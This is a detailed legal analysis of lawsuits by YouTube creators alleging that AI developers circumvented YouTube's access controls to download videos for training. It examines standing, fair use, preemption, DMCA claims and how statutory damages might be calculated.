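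Unlike the other three datasets, HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos, has developers who offer what they call a commercial licence. But it contains few of the plaintiffs' videos, and they list none from Golfholics. If Amazon used only HowTo100M out of the four, these lists would not connect any Golfholics video to Amazon.

But the creators can hardly be expected to know what is in a training collection that Amazon has kept private. In their brief against OpenAI, they cite *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), in which the Ninth Circuit accepted that plaintiffs may plead on information and belief when the defendant holds the relevant facts. The inference still has to be plausible, and Whitehead will have to decide whether the popularity of these datasets makes it so, unless the creators added something stronger in their amended complaint.

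If he rules for Amazon on this point, developers will have a reason to say as little as possible about their training data. Apple's researchers published the name of their dataset, and the creators used that disclosure to sue. Amazon described its data only in general terms, so it can now argue that the creators are guessing.

#### Companies that have argued about other things

Nvidia's lawyers argued that YouTube's measures are only copy controls and that evading its download monitoring is not circumvention. They did not make the link to the videos one of their main grounds. OpenAI's main arguments, as the creators summarise them, also concern the measures. Neither company has conceded that it downloaded anything. A defendant can leave a factual dispute for later if it thinks it can win on the law first.

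In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar found that three authors had plausibly alleged that Nvidia trained one of its language models on a dataset containing their books. He also refused to dismiss their allegations about models they could not identify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

Tigar is also hearing the creators' suit against Meta, so his approach to the books is encouraging for them. But the authors sued for infringement, which covers copying a book even if someone else put it online first. The creators have to prove more, because possessing or copying their videos is not circumvention.

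#### The lists themselves need checking

The plaintiffs count more videos from Fisher and the h3h3 Productions channel in Panda-70M than in HD-VILA-100M, even though all of Panda-70M's videos supposedly came from HD-VILA-100M. They count eight of Fisher's videos in Panda-70M but only two in HD-VILA-100M, and 155 h3h3 Productions videos in Panda-70M but 146 in HD-VILA-100M. Snap may have used a longer version of Microsoft's list than the one the plaintiffs searched, or somebody may have miscounted.

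The difference is unlikely to matter for Ted Entertainment, which has hundreds of videos on each list. It could matter for Fisher in the ByteDance case, where his link through HD-VILA-100M depends on two videos. If ByteDance used a version of the list without them, or tried to download them and failed, he might have no claim against it.

### When and where the downloading happened

The lawsuits describe YouTube's measures mostly as they work now, but the companies may have collected the creators' footage years ago. OpenAI argues that the creators have not adequately alleged that the five measures were in place when it supposedly bypassed them. The creators answer that YouTube applied its measures automatically when they published their videos, and that OpenAI downloaded the videos later.

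That is probably enough for a complaint, but it won't be enough at trial. YouTube changes its systems, so the measures protecting a video when it was downloaded may differ from those in place when it was uploaded. The creators will need the history of each measure as well as the date of each download. Yout and the record industry were already litigating over the rolling cipher by 2022, which gives the creators some help with its history.

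Dates also matter because a plaintiff generally has three years to bring a DMCA claim, and ByteDance argued that the creators' own allegations suggested they were too late. The creators sued on 23 December 2025, so the three-year period reaches back to 23 December 2022. Microsoft's researchers released HD-VILA-100M in 2021. If ByteDance downloaded the videos soon afterwards, the creators would have to rely on a rule that delays the start of the three years.

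Courts in the Ninth Circuit generally start the time limit for copyright claims when the owner discovered the violation or reasonably should have. That could help the creators, because YouTubers have no obvious way to tell that a company has downloaded their videos. The companies could reply that the creators should have known once researchers published a paper naming the dataset. The creators would then argue that YouTubers, such as a golf instructor, have no reason to read computer science papers.

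ByteDance also objected that the creators had not alleged any circumvention inside the United States. American copyright law generally does not cover acts abroad. The defendant is ByteDance Inc., a Delaware company based in San Jose, California, but the ByteDance group is Chinese. If engineers at another ByteDance company did the downloading in China, the American company could argue that it was the wrong defendant and that the law did not apply. The creators might answer that the requests reached YouTube servers in the United States, but they would have to prove it.

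Corley let the case continue despite these objections, but the defendant could raise them again with evidence. The location is likely to be less of a problem in the suits against Apple, Snap and Amazon, although an American company can rent computers in other countries.

### The harm the creators must show

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which means a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court could remedy. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that breaking a statute does not automatically cause a concrete injury. Losing money is a concrete injury, and a less tangible harm may also qualify if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit.

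#### ByteDance's objection

ByteDance argued that the creators had not alleged any lost revenue or fall in the value of their videos. It considered it too vague for them to complain that the company took the videos without permission or payment. It also argued that losing control of a work, or the chance to license it, is a harm from copyright infringement and not from circumvention.

ByteDance relied partly on *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), a New York case about a different part of the DMCA. Two news publishers accused OpenAI of removing copyright information, such as authors' names, from articles it used for training. The judge dismissed the case because the publishers had not shown actual harm from the removal.

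Another New York judge reached the opposite result in a similar suit by the news organisation The Intercept. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. Open AI, Inc* (2025) explains that The Intercept had standing because its DMCA claim involved the same kind of harm to property as a copyright claim. The judge found the harm concrete because of this resemblance to copyright infringement, which directly undercuts ByteDance's argument that the resemblance was a reason to disregard the creators' harm.

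The Intercept decision seems closer to the Supreme Court's test, which requires the harm to resemble a traditional one but doesn't require the plaintiff to have a valid claim under the older law. But neither New York decision binds a judge in California, and neither concerns circumvention.

#### Possible kinds of harm

The most straightforward harm is lost advertising income, since a download program gets the video without playing ads. The loss from one download would be tiny, but standing doesn't require a large loss.

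A developer could argue that the creators lost nothing, because its program would not have watched any ads. The creators would then have to show what the developer would have done if it had respected YouTube's measures. It might have paid for the footage or trained on something else.

Lost licence fees fit that argument better. Chmura alleges that creators are losing part of an emerging market for training licences. She points to a YouTube setting that lets creators permit outside companies to train on their videos. The setting is off by default, and creators can allow particular companies or all of them. It shows that creators can give or refuse permission, but not that any company would have paid for it.

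The creators could also compare circumvention to trespass. In their brief against OpenAI, they quote a federal appeals court's description of section 1201 as a ban on "digital trespass". A landowner can traditionally sue a trespasser who caused no damage, so the comparison could establish a concrete harm without proof of lost money. Its obvious weakness is that Google owns the servers, so the creators would have to argue that the AI company trespassed on their works rather than on the computers that held them.

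Corley found that the creators had plausibly alleged harm, according to Law360's summary of the ruling. It is unclear which kind of harm persuaded her. In the other suits, a ruling based on lost advertising income would help a creator whose channel carries no advertisements less than one based on loss of control over the work.

#### Whether the owner of a video can sue over YouTube's lock

The DMCA lets "any person injured" by a violation sue. ByteDance separately argued that the creators did not qualify under that provision because YouTube designed and runs every measure. Its lawyers called the creators "passive beneficiaries" of YouTube's rules and warned that their theory would create millions of possible plaintiffs.

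They cited *VidAngel v. ClearPlay* (2023), in which a Utah judge refused to let a company sue over circumvention of measures in which it had no legal interest. That company complained of unfair competition, whereas the creators own the works behind the measures and so have a much closer connection to the alleged violation.

ByteDance argued that copyright owners can't sue over measures they don't run, while SerpApi argued against Google that a platform can't sue over works it doesn't own. If judges accepted both arguments, almost nobody could enforce the ban for videos on YouTube. That outcome fits poorly with the words "any person injured", which both judges in the SerpApi cases read more broadly.

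#### Harm after the first ruling

An allegation of harm is enough only at the start of a case. The creators will need evidence of harm if a defendant asks for judgment before trial, and they will have to prove the harm at trial if ByteDance disputes it. Apple did not make standing one of its three main grounds, but it can still raise the issue, because a federal judge must dismiss a case at any stage if the plaintiff turns out to have no standing.

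The issue also grows if a judge certifies a class, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. Even if the three lead plaintiffs prove their own losses, the defendant could argue that many other YouTubers in the class lost nothing.

### What the creators need from discovery

The most useful documents would be the companies' download records. Every YouTube video has its own identifier, so the creators could check a company's records for the videos on their channels. The records might also contain dates, IP addresses and error messages, which would help show when YouTube refused a request and what the company did next.

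A dataset list is weaker evidence because it shows only which videos a company could have looked for. Some creators delete videos or make them private after a list comes out, and some downloads fail. The creators told the Seattle court that the lists would identify the members of the class. An inventory of the files that Amazon actually stored would identify them more reliably.

If a company no longer has its download records, the creators can look for indirect evidence:

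- The code for the training project may show which download program the engineers used and whether they set it to switch IP addresses.
- Bills for rented computers may show when and where the work took place.
- Engineers' messages may mention YouTube's blocks or discuss how to avoid them.
- Contracts may show that a supplier collected the footage, and on whose instructions.

The case would be more complicated if a supplier had downloaded the videos. If Apple or Amazon told a contractor to download particular videos from YouTube, the creators could argue that the contractor acted for the company. That would be harder to argue if a business had downloaded the footage on its own initiative and later sold copies. The creators might then have to sue the supplier.

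The records would also test the creators' claim that each clip involved a separate act of circumvention. They allege about 130 million downloads for HD-VG-130M, which comes from roughly 1.5 million videos. That would mean going back to YouTube more than 80 times for the average video, even though one download would be enough.

Other evidence would have to come from Google, whose engineers know when YouTube introduced each measure, whether ordinary playback can work without it, and what happens to a request that fails a check. The creators or the companies can subpoena Google for documents and testimony. Google may resist giving details that would help others defeat the measures, in which case a judge could restrict who sees them.

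After Suno disclosed its YouTube downloads in discovery, the record companies could allege that it had used yt-dlp and an older program, youtube-dl, to get past the rolling cipher. A similar disclosure by Apple would settle who downloaded the videos, and the parties could then focus on whether the method was illegal.

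## Copyright infringement and other claims

A developer that downloads Matt Fisher's putting lesson copies it, and copying a work without permission is the usual way to infringe copyright. The creators suing Apple did not claim infringement, largely because most YouTube videos are unregistered. An infringement suit would also have to overcome a fair use defence. State-law claims need no registration, but judges have dismissed several for duplicating federal copyright law.

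### The registration requirement

Fisher has owned the copyright in his lesson since he recorded it, but he can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the lesson or refused to. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that applying for registration is not enough.

Owners can register late, but this is expensive for people who post constantly. The Copyright Office set its standard online fee at $65 in 2020. At that price, Ted Entertainment would pay about $377,000 to register its 5,800 videos one by one. Owners who register late also generally can't claim statutory damages for infringement that began before registration. Without statutory damages, Fisher would have to prove how much money he lost from a single copy of a putting lesson.

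The registration requirement is an even bigger obstacle to a class action. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The class settlement covered only about 480,000 titles, partly because some copies were duplicates and partly because it excluded books that had not been registered in time. Publishers routinely register books, but YouTubers rarely register videos, so a similar class of YouTubers might have very few members.

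### Fair use in late 2026

Creators who have registered their videos still face a fair use defense. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market.

Ted Entertainment has been on both sides of the fair use defence. In 2017 a New York judge held that the Kleins had made fair use of another YouTuber's footage in a reaction video. Ted Entertainment later sued a streamer who, during a livestream, had watched and criticised its documentary about the political commentator Hasan Piker. The judge ruled for the streamer on the pleadings, before any trial, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Saber* (2026). That decision is of little use in predicting Apple's chances, because training a model involves no commentary on the video, but it shows that a court can reject an infringement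 claim at this early stage.

Whether AI training is fair use remains unsettled in the United States, as Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, wrote in November. Two California judges reached the issue in June 2025, both in cases about books:

- In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.
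- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

The judges disagreed about what counts as harm. Chhabria thought a model could hurt authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never reproduced theirs. Alsup compared that argument to complaining that schools teach children to write. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stressed that each decision depended on its own evidence. The Copyright Office had similarly reported a month earlier that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not.

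#### The first appeals court ruling

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against an AI developer in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

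ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered the question. The writers used headnotes for many of the questions. Headnotes are the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its Westlaw service. The trial judge had found that ROSS infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

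Montgomery-Reeves called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose much like Thomson Reuters's own, and it wanted to take Westlaw's customers. It advertised comparable prices, and some law firms switched.

Apple could distinguish *ROSS* in two ways. First, ROSS's program did not generate anything new, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court emphasized this. Second, Apple does not run a rival golf channel, and a viewer who wants to putt better still needs Fisher. The competition argument would be stronger for someone who sells stock footage, since a customer who needs five seconds of a ball rolling into a hole might generate the clip instead of buying it.

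Other cases are still to be decided, including one in California in which music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge has sent mixed signals about fair use. On 21 October she appeared open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from a model might be fair, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute.

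None of these cases concerns video, and none settles how a judge would treat footage that a developer obtained by bypassing YouTube's measures. Alsup's ruling on the pirated library suggests that the source of a copy can count against the developer. Fisher, however, had put his work online for anyone to watch, which the authors in *Bartz* had not.

### The record companies' infringement claims

The record companies suing Suno and Udio do plead infringement, so they must prove that they own valid copyrights in the recordings and that the defendant copied them. They can prove ownership much more easily than a large class of YouTubers could, and Suno has made the copying easier to prove too. In an answer filed on 20 October, it admitted taking training audio from YouTube with yt-dlp, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It also admitted building its models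 from millions of recordings.

Suno relies on fair use and on copyright misuse, a defence against owners who try to use a copyright to control more than the law allows. Universal and Sony's original suit, from June 2024, covers 560 recordings. They wanted to add many more, but Judge Saylor said the additions belonged in a parallel case. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reported that they filed that case in September over 60,202 recordings.

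On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the new suit until the judge decides fair use in the old one on summary judgment (without a trial), according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). That decision could now affect far more than 560 recordings, because both suits concern the same training practices.

Sony did the same in New York, filing a new suit over thousands of recordings after a judge refused to let it expand its first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a chart by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows that a third of the Suno case and two thirds of the Udio case had settled by May.

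For these companies, circumvention is a second chance. If Suno wins on fair use, it may be the only claim they have left.

### Unjust enrichment and unfair competition

David Millette, a YouTuber, tried to avoid both registration and fair use by suing under state law. In August 2024, more than a year before Ted Entertainment's first circumvention suit, he brought proposed class actions against OpenAI, Nvidia and Google over their use of YouTube videos for AI. He pleaded two claims:

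- Unjust enrichment requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant gained a benefit at the plaintiff's expense and that it would be unjust to let the defendant keep it.
- California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of them.

Both descriptions seem to fit a company that trains a commercial model on other people's videos without paying. There is no reported ruling on either claim in Millette's suits. He voluntarily dropped his suits against Google and Nvidia, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. His suit against OpenAI moved to New York, where it joined the authors' and news publishers' cases before Judge Stein. Stein's decision in another publisher's case suggests both claims would do badly.

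#### Preemption

Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts some state claims, meaning that federal law displaces them. A claim is preempted if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers, such as a video or an article, and would enforce a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. A claim can avoid preemption if it requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from infringement.

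In December 2025, Stein applied this test to the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had enriched itself by training on its articles. Ziff Davis argued that it was complaining about the *use* of its articles to develop new technology, not about copying. Stein dismissed the claim because he thought it was still based on the unauthorised use of copyrighted work and was therefore in substance an infringement claim. Sookman notes that the ruling followed two California decisions on AI training, *Doe v. GitHub* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

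*Reddit v. SerpApi* is closer to the YouTube cases because Reddit also alleged circumvention. Judge Engelmayer still dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims. The circumvention could have been the extra element, since someone can infringe copyright without getting past any technical measure, but Loeb & Loeb explain that he saw unauthorised copying as the core of both claims and did not think the circumvention made them different in kind from a copyright claim.

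He did keep Reddit's claim of civil conspiracy, an agreement to commit a wrong. The underlying wrong was the DMCA violation, and the claim required an agreement to commit it, which infringement does not. The creators could try the same claim against a developer and a contractor that collected videos for it, but they would need evidence of an agreement, and the claim would fail if the circumvention claim did.

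Preemption especially hurts owners of unregistered videos. It depends on the kind of work and the kind of right, not on whether the owner can sue under copyright law. A YouTuber can therefore lose a state claim because it resembles infringement, yet be unable to sue for infringement because the video isn't registered. The circumvention claim avoids this problem because it arises under federal law.

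### Removal of copyright information

Another part of the DMCA, section 1202, protects copyright management information, which is information attached to a work that identifies it or its owner, such as a title, an author's name or a copyright notice. Fisher's video title and channel name could qualify. Courts generally don't require registration for this claim, so it might seem a natural addition to the creators' suits.

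The section bans intentionally removing the information and also bans distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed it. In either case, the defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that the act would help or conceal infringement.

Ziff Davis brought both the removal claim and the distribution claim against OpenAI, and both survived. Sookman reports that the removal claim went ahead because Ziff Davis had alleged that OpenAI stripped the information from training copies with reason to know that this could help users infringe. Stein let the distribution claim proceed partly because Ziff Davis alleged that ChatGPT gives users copies of articles and that OpenAI's terms transfer ownership of the output to them. Ziff Davis had also found hundreds of full articles, without the information, in a sample of training data that OpenAI published.

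Video creators have less basis for claiming that developers unlawfully removed identifying information from their work. Panda-70M contains no footage, so publishing it did not distribute copies of anyone's video, and its list of page addresses lets anyone trace a clip to its owner. The clips that a developer cuts for training may well have lost their titles and channel names, but the creators would have to show that the developer removed this information on purpose and had reason to know how this would affect infringement.

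Knowledge and intent can be hard to plead. Some storm videographers accused Al Jazeera of putting false copyright information on weather footage on YouTube. A California judge dismissed that claim because they had not plausibly alleged that the network intended to aid infringement, but let them try again, according to Law360's *Al Jazeera Beats DMCA Claim, For Now, In Storm Video Suit*.

Fair use can also defeat a claim that copyright information was removed. In *Kadrey*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) had already held that Meta's copying of the plaintiffs' books was fair use. The court reasoned that because fair use is not infringement, removing the copyright information could not have furthered any infringement, and it rejected the claim. A creator who pleads removal to avoid the registration requirement may therefore still have to argue about fair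 use.

### YouTube's terms and computer-access law

Ted Entertainment alleges that Apple violated YouTube's terms of service, but doesn't sue for breach of contract. Such a claim requires a contract, a breach and resulting harm. The contract that forbids scraping is between YouTube and its users. Fisher has his own agreement with YouTube but none with Apple. Under California law, he would have to show that YouTube and its users meant their agreement to benefit creators, and that letting him enforce it would fit its purpose.

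Google would not have that problem, but copyright law could still preempt its claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Alsup dismissed the social media company X's contract claim against a business that scraped public posts. He thought X was using its terms to control copying of its users' material, which would interfere with the balance Congress had struck in copyright law. Other courts have been more willing to enforce such terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a promise not to copy differs from copyright because it binds only the people who made it.

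California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act may be more useful. It bans knowingly accessing a computer and taking or copying data without permission. In September 2025, Judge Consuelo Marshall in Los Angeles let the website Famous Birthdays pursue a claim under the act against Passes, an influencer-marketing site that had allegedly scraped its celebrity biographies. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that bypassing technical measures was enough for the alleged conduct to count as "without permission".

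The allegations against Apple are similar, but Famous Birthdays was suing over its own website, while Google owns YouTube's servers. The Act also lets an owner of data sue, so Fisher could argue that the video file is his data even though Google stores it. He would also have to show damage or loss, and Apple would probably argue preemption, citing Engelmayer's view that circumvention did not keep Reddit's state claims from being preempted.

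### How the claims have fared

The creators have had the most success with their circumvention claims. The table compares these with other claims, including some from cases about text. "Survived" means only that a judge let the claim continue.

| Claim | Case | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Creators against Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Runway | Survived |
| Circumvention | Record companies against Suno and Udio | Survived |
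| Circumvention | *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* | Failed: robots.txt is not an access control |
| Infringement | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | Succeeded on 2,243 headnotes: not fair use |
| Infringement | *Kadrey v. Meta* | Failed for training: fair use on that evidence |
| Infringement | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was fair use, the pirated library was not; settled |
| Infringement | Record companies against Suno and Udio | Undecided |
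| Removal of copyright information | *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* | Survived |
| Removal of copyright information | *Kadrey v. Meta* | Failed: the copying was fair use |
| Unjust enrichment | *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*; *Reddit v. SerpApi* | Failed: preempted |
| Unfair competition | *Reddit v. SerpApi* | Failed: preempted |
| Unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Millette against OpenAI | Undecided |
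| Unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Millette against Nvidia and Google | Dropped |
| Civil conspiracy | *Reddit v. SerpApi* | Survived |
| California computer-access law | *Famous Birthdays v. Passes* | Survived |
| Breach of YouTube's terms | None of the creators' suits against Apple, Snap or Amazon | Untested |

### Can fair use excuse circumvention?

If a judge decided that training a video generator on Fisher's lesson was fair use, an infringement claim would fail. It is less clear what would happen to his claim that Apple circumvented an access control to get the lesson. Fair use could be a defence to that claim, or it could affect the claim indirectly if the law bans only circumvention connected to infringement.

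#### Courts disagree about a link to infringement

The disagreement goes back to *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a Federal Circuit case about garage door openers. Chamberlain's openers used a "rolling code", a signal that changed with each use. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the doors without following the code. The court held that section 1201(a) covers only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright protects. Homeowners did not infringe copyright by opening their own garages, so Chamberlain lost. The judges feared that a company could otherwise put a trivial lock on any product containing software and use it to shut out competitors or prevent fair use.

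A year later, in *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware*, the Federal Circuit used the same reasoning to protect a repair company that had bypassed a password system to read error messages.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard*. It pointed out that section 1201(b) refers to protecting "a right of a copyright owner", while section 1201(a) refers only to access. In its view, Congress had given owners a new right to prevent circumvention, separate from the right to prevent copying. The judges acknowledged the Federal Circuit's policy concerns but thought the statute's wording prevented them from acting on those concerns.

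All of Ted Entertainment's suits are in the Ninth Circuit, so the creators there don't need to show infringement. The rule is less certain in New York, where YouTube users are suing Runway. Engelmayer declined to decide the question in the Reddit case because he thought Reddit had shown a sufficient link, according to Loeb & Loeb. The Federal Circuit decided *Storage Technology* on appeal from Massachusetts, where the record companies are suing Suno, but its decision doesn't bind the judges there.

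A court that required a link to copyright infringement could still rule for the creators. Saving a whole video makes a copy, which is usually infringement unless the law excuses it. Registration should not matter here, because it determines when an owner can sue for infringement, not whether infringement happened. The developer's best defense would be that the copy was fair use.

The court would then have to decide whether to judge the download separately from the training. Alsup did something similar in *Bartz* when he separated Anthropic's pirated library from the training itself. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their eventual purpose, an approach that is better for developers. Under it, a finding that the training was fair could also mean that the circumvention was not linked to infringement.

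#### Fair use as a direct defence

Developers could also argue that fair use excuses circumvention outright, because section 1201(c) preserves "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". The creators would answer that this provision preserves defences only to infringement claims, and they aren't alleging infringement.

The Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal in the DVD case against people who posted decryption software online, that the DMCA covers circumvention, not what people do with the material afterwards. This supports the creators' argument. The case was about distributing a tool, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a developer that uses one, and it will make the defence difficult for Runway and Udio.

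The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether fair use can be a defence to a section 1201 claim. The judges expressly left the question open in MDY's case, where MDY had not argued that its customers' use of the game was fair. Apple did not include fair use in its three grounds for dismissal, but it could still raise the defence. It would then have to explain why Congress created a separate procedure for excusing circumvention if fair use already did so.

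#### The Librarian's exemptions

Under that procedure, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. The Librarian can exempt a class of works when the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses of those works, or is likely to. An exemption lets people bypass access controls on those works but doesn't legalise dealing in bypass tools.

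The procedure supports the creators' reading of the law. If anyone with a fair purpose could already bypass an access control, film teachers and documentary makers would have little reason to ask for permission to copy short clips. Developers could reply that a three-year cycle is too slow to protect every fair use, and that Congress kept the general defence for that reason.

The exemptions that the Librarian granted in October 2024 include one for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections. It comes close to describing AI training, but its conditions exclude what the creators say Apple did:

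- The researcher must be affiliated with a nonprofit college or university, or be working under the direction of someone who is.
- The purpose must be scholarly research and teaching.
- The films must be on DVD or Blu-ray, or available as digital downloads, and the institution must own its copies or have a licence with no time limit.

A YouTube stream does not meet the last condition, even if a university does the research. A separate exemption for criticism and commentary covers streamed video, but only for short portions and specified users, such as teachers and documentary makers.

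In 2024, the Librarian also refused an exemption for researchers who wanted to test AI models for bias and other faults. A company that wanted to copy millions of videos to build a commercial model would be asking for much more. The current exemptions run until October 2027. By law, new ones would apply only to the following three years, so they would not cover downloads that Apple has already made.

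## What the creators could win

If the creators prove their claim against Apple, section 1203 of the DMCA lets the court award them damages and legal fees and order Apple to stop the violation. The damages for each act of circumvention are fairly small, so the total depends mostly on how the court counts acts and whether the three plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a whole class.

### Damages under section 1203

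Plaintiffs can choose between actual and statutory damages at any time before final judgment, so the creators can see the evidence first.

Actual damages cover what the plaintiff lost through the circumvention, plus any profits the defendant made from it. Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs allege lost licence fees and a fall in the market value of their videos, but they would need evidence of how much they lost. If Apple has never sold the model, there may be no profits to claim.

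Statutory damages don't require proof of financial loss. The official text in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* lets the court award between $200 and $2,500 "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". Owners of unregistered videos can claim these damages, so they are much more useful to YouTubers than the statutory damages for infringement.

In their first complaint against Apple, the creators asked for the most the law allows "per violation" and named no figure. For circumvention, the maximum is $2,500, even if Apple acted wilfully. Some summaries of the case give $150,000 per violation, but that is the maximum for wilful infringement of a registered work, which the creators have not claimed. Infringement damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, according to *Statutory Damages*, a chapter on copyright remedies.

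In the *VidAngel* damages trial, the jury awarded the studios $75,000 per work for infringement and $1,250 per work for circumvention, on 819 works, according to BYU's *Willful infringement leads to multi million dollar damages*. Circumvention accounted for only about $1 million of the $62.4 million total.

The court may also order the losing side to pay the winner's reasonable attorney's fees. This could help creators with small claims, but Apple could ask for its fees too if it won.

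### An example using Panda-70M

The plaintiffs count 508 of their own videos in Panda-70M. If Apple downloaded all of them and each download was one act of circumvention, statutory damages would be between $101,600 and $1.27 million.

The table illustrates how the figure depends on what counts as an act. It is not a forecast. The last column uses the Panda-70M paper's counts of 3.8 million source videos and 70.8 million clips, and assumes that Apple unlawfully downloaded everything on the list.

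| One act is | Plaintiffs' 508 videos | All of Panda-70M |
|---|---|---|
| The whole download run | $200 to $2,500 | $200 to $2,500 |
| Each video | $101,600 to $1.27 million | $760 million to $9.5 billion |
| Each clip | About $1.9 million to $24 million | About $14 billion to $177 billion |

The clip figure for the plaintiffs assumes about 19 clips per video, the average. With the creators' own count of 3,098,462 source videos and one act per video, the range for the whole dataset would be about $620 million to $7.7 billion.

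Even the lower total is probably too high for Panda-70M alone. The proposed class includes only people and businesses in the United States, and many English-language channels belong to people elsewhere. Some videos had probably disappeared from YouTube before Apple could have fetched them. Videos from any other dataset that Apple scraped would raise the total.

### How courts count acts

A copyright owner gets one statutory award for each work infringed, however many copies the defendant made. For circumvention, Congress set the award per act, so in principle a defendant could owe several awards for one video.

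The creators rely on this to argue that Apple committed a separate act for every clip, but that count would make sense only if Apple's software returned to YouTube for each one.

Apple could argue that running one program through one list of videos was a single act. That argument is hard to accept if the software had to solve the rolling cipher separately for each video, as the creators allege. It is stronger for IP blocking, because one change of IP address might let a program collect thousands of videos. If a judge found that only the address changes broke the law, the judge might count those changes instead of the videos.

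A download that bypasses several measures might also count as several acts. The creators treat the cipher, the session links and the tokens as separate access controls. If bypassing each one counted separately, the per-video figures in the table would triple.

Past awards offer only limited guidance. The case with the most similar facts is the record companies' suit against Tofig Kurbanov, who ran two websites that saved audio from YouTube videos. The companies listed 1,618 copyrights and asked for $50,000 for each infringement and $1,250 for each DMCA violation, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Recommends $83 Million Piracy Damages Award Against YouTube Rippers* (2021). Their total of $82,922,500 corresponds to one DMCA violation per recording. A magistrate judge recommended that amount, and the district judge awarded it, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Wins $83 Million in Piracy Damages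 From YouTube Rippers*.

Kurbanov's sites had almost 32 million American users in 2018, according to a court filing by UMG Recordings and other labels, so people had probably saved the most popular recordings many times. The labels asked for one award per recording, so the judges did not have to decide whether more than one was possible.

Other courts have counted users or devices. In *Blizzard v. Reeves* (2010), a federal judge in Los Angeles awarded $200 for each of 427,393 users of an unauthorised World of Warcraft server, about $85 million in total. In *Sony v. Filipiak* (2005), a judge in Seeborg's district held that a seller of chips for bypassing the PlayStation's protections owed a separate award for each chip sold. But those defendants supplied devices or services to other people, whereas Apple allegedly downloaded videos for itself, and the statute lists devices and services separately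 from acts of circumvention.

Circumvention awards can be very large. In April 2026, a New York judge awarded Spotify and several record companies $322 million against Anna's Archive, an online pirate library. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) reported that just over $22 million was for infringement and the rest went to Spotify for circumvention. If the circumvention award was statutory damages, the judge must have counted roughly 120,000 acts or more. But Anna's Archive never appeared in court to argue its side, and Spotify is unlikely to collect.

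One act per video seems the most likely count if the creators prove their allegations about the cipher. That count follows from how the software is supposed to work and matches the per-work awards in the *VidAngel* and Kurbanov cases.

### What could lower or raise the award

A court can reduce the damages, even to nothing, if the defendant proves that it didn't know it was breaking the law and had no reason to think it was. The law, as published on govinfo, also requires a court to cancel damages against nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters that prove the same thing. Apple is none of these, so it could get only the discretionary reduction.

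Apple could reasonably argue that the law was unsettled, since no appeals court had decided whether YouTube's measures control access. The creators could answer that anyone who saved videos from YouTube already had warning from the Kurbanov award and the 2022 *Yout* ruling. They also cite an April 2024 interview in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that downloading "video bits" was a clear violation of the site's terms. Those warnings would matter only if they came before Apple's downloads, and Mohan was talking about terms of service, not circumvention. Evidence that Apple's engineers changed IP addresses after being blocked would probably hurt Apple more.

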